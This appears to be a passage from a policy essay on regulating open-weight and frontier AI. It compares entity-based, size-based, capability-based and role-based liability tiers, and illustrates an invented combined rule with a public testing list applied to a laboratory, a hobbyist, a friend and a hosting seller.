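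### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as organisations, not to particular models. They suggest, for example, covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

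They argue in part that training compute is becoming a worse measure of capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when it used more computing power to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. As computing becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover more models that are no longer near the frontier.

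Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and whether some compute should be counted twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. States might answer differently, so the same model could be regulated in one state but not another.

They are wary of using dangerous capabilities as the trigger instead of spending, because researchers still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to detect them. A capability trigger would also discourage developers from investigating their own models, as the threat of lawsuits does. A spending trigger does not depend on test results.

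Some risks come from how a company behaves rather than from any one model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build powerful systems, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety procedures. Rules about models would miss both. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole firm behaves. Companies also change more slowly than models, so legislators would not have to update a company-based trigger as often.

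They expect companies to have trouble avoiding the rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law, and an attempt by one of the few frontier companies would be obvious.

The argument for regulating the company is persuasive when developers keep their models private and change them constantly, but less so when they publish the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast banks with drug makers, whose actions after a sale usually don't make the product riskier. Published weights are like drugs in that the developer loses control of them, but other people can then make them more dangerous. Regulating the company can still influence its decision to publish.

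The hobbyist would be far outside this regime, because the trigger is more than three million times the 300 dollars he spent. The laboratory might be outside it too. Its training run cost about 300 million dollars, so the rule would cover it only if it spent more than another 700 million on research and development that year. Otherwise, it could publish a highly capable model, and neither it nor anyone who modified the model would have any duties under the rule.

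Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap. They say that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and that they do not have "any very good answer" for the remaining risks. In their view, strict rules on possessing powerful models might be conceivable, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in defences for critical infrastructure.

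The gap may open fairly soon. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the leading closed ones and reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The three American state laws do not fill the gap, because their main penalties apply only above a revenue threshold.

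### Four positions on tiers

The simplest position is that the law should have no tiers. A victim loses the same amount whoever supplied the model, and a friend's copy is identical to a hobbyist's. A single rule also leaves no threshold to evade. This position is most convincing for compensation, because any reduction in a supplier's liability would leave victims with less.

The best reply is that suppliers of the same file can differ greatly in what they knew and what they could have done. The laboratory could have tested its model before release, while the friend could not have tested it and may have had no reason to think of doing so. One rule for both would be too strict for the friend or too lenient for the laboratory.

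Supporters of lighter rules for smaller firms argue that compliance has fixed costs, which weigh most on those firms. Large companies may therefore gain from heavy regulation if it drives out their competitors. *The California Report* treats proportionate burdens as part of good regulation, and American law already exempts many businesses with annual revenue below $500,000 from some wage and hour record-keeping.

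A supplier's size is a weak sign of danger when models can be copied for free. Size limits also encourage large companies to work through small ones to avoid stricter rules. Williams and colleagues describe how an upstream developer could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune a model on data that the main business is not allowed to use. A legislature can help small suppliers more safely by making compliance cheaper, for instance through free tests, than by exempting them.

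Others would grade suppliers by the capability of the model, whatever their size. Özcan and colleagues come close to this by proposing to tie openness to evidence of safety. They describe how, in 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. They acknowledge that general scores do not measure the danger that worried Anthropic. But the contrast shows how much currently depends on each company's own judgement, and a common capability standard would reduce that dependence.

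One reply is that a standard is premature while experts disagree about what to measure. Astral Codex Ten makes a political argument for waiting, that governments respond slowly to predicted disasters and quickly to actual ones, so they will restrict open weights after the first serious attack, which will probably be small. The post acknowledges that AI could improve so fast that models go from helping terrorists a little to helping them enormously with no such attack in between. A more basic problem is that a restriction passed after the first attack cannot recall weights already published, which is a reason to agree on the tests beforehand, even if very few models fail them at first.

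A capability tier alone would also cover too many harmless people, as would a broad offence of transferring dangerous weights. This is the main argument for tiers by role and purpose. English judges sentencing drug offenders already consider the offender's role as well as the quantity, and Britain's offence for child abuse image generators depends on what the tool is for. Such tiers match our ordinary sense of blame and would leave most hobbyists alone.

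But they do little about a well-meaning supplier of a dangerous model. Proof is also slow and expensive, so a regulator could rarely act before the release, when acting would do the most good.

### An illustration of a combined rule

Capability is the best test of whether a model needs special rules, while role and knowledge are better tests of what a particular person should have done. The rule below is an invented example that combines these tests, and many of its details could be different.

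A public testing body would examine new models above a compute threshold before anyone published their weights. The threshold would only determine which models to test, so a poor one would waste some tests but would not by itself make anyone liable. The testers would remove a model's refusals and measure how much it helps with a few named dangers, such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. If it helped substantially more than publicly available models, the body would put it on a public list. The testers could also add models that had already been published.

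A supplier of an unlisted model would have no duties under this rule, though other laws would still apply. A listing would cover versions made from the listed model. Small suppliers would therefore not have to measure anything, but they would have to check whether their model, or the model it came from, was on the list.

The duty would then depend on the supplier's role:

| Supplier | Duty for a listed model | What makes a breach more serious |
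|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, as original developer | Do not publish the weights unless it can show that the risk is acceptable without safeguards | Skipping the test, ignoring the result |
| Hobbyist, as modifier | Spot-check safety after any change; if he knowingly altered safeguards or has reason to believe the risk rose, register and show that it is acceptable | Knowing about misuse, expecting many recipients, taking payment |
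| Friend, passing on a copy | Do not supply someone he knows, or has good reason to believe, is likely to use it for serious harm | Knowing of a particular plan |
| Seller, hosting for others | Monitor for serious misuse and cut off users who attempt it | Keeping a suspicious customer for the money |

The seller would have a duty to monitor because he controls access, but whether he was paid would affect how much he had to do. Someone who charges 200 subscribers can reasonably spend part of the income on checking them. Williams and colleagues consider EU rules on chemicals that can be used to make bombs a useful precedent because they require suppliers to verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious transactions.

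Careless breaches would lead to fines and claims for compensation, and only people who knew of a serious danger would face criminal penalties. The rule would not reduce what anyone owed to victims. Some suppliers would still be unable to pay, so the rule relies more on duties that apply before release than on the threat of damages.

### The rule applied to the four suppliers

Suppose the laboratory publishes its model without submitting it for testing. A month later, the testers find that the model, with its refusals removed, gives substantial new help with attacks on power stations, and they list it. The hobbyist then removes the refusals and posts his version, the seller starts hosting it, and the friend copies it for his acquaintance.

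The laboratory has committed the most serious regulatory breach, because its decision made all the others possible. The same would be true of a start-up with no sales, though a fine based on turnover would be smaller.

The hobbyist has breached his duty by publishing a version he cannot show to be acceptable. Being unpaid would not excuse him, but it could reduce the penalty. If he had instead fine-tuned the model to take medical notes, he would only have had to run the spot-check and repair any safeguards he had accidentally weakened.

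The friend has done nothing wrong if he had no reason to suspect his acquaintance. If he knew the acquaintance was planning to attack a power station, he would face a criminal penalty, which could reasonably be heavier than the hobbyist's even though he supplied only one copy. The seller would comply by watching for misuse and acting on it.

The combined rule does better on the four tests than any single measure, but it is imperfect. It follows risk fairly closely and would cover few suppliers if the list stayed short. Moving a model to a subsidiary or another account would not change its listing. But any fine-tuning changes the file, so the list could not identify versions by an exact match, and uploaders often don't record which model they started from. A supplier whose model is several versions removed from a listed one might not know of the connection. He should have a defence if he made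 a reasonable check, though people who hide a model's origin would try to use the same defence. Criminals could also use the public list to decide which models to look for.

A list based on mass-casualty capability would leave out many harmful models. A small image model that produces sexual deepfakes of one woman can ruin her life. Purpose-based offences like Britain's would have to cover such cases, because a capability threshold low enough to include them would also include most ordinary image models.

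The rule handles combinations of models worst. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with a highly capable AI agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but together they could be. Suppose two hobbyists who have never met publish such models, and the testers examine each one and list neither. Somebody then writes and posts a short program that connects them. Neither hobbyist has breached a duty, and the person who wrote the program has not modified or supplied a listed model. The testers could examine models in pairs, but 100 models make 4,950 pairs, and an attacker could connect three models.
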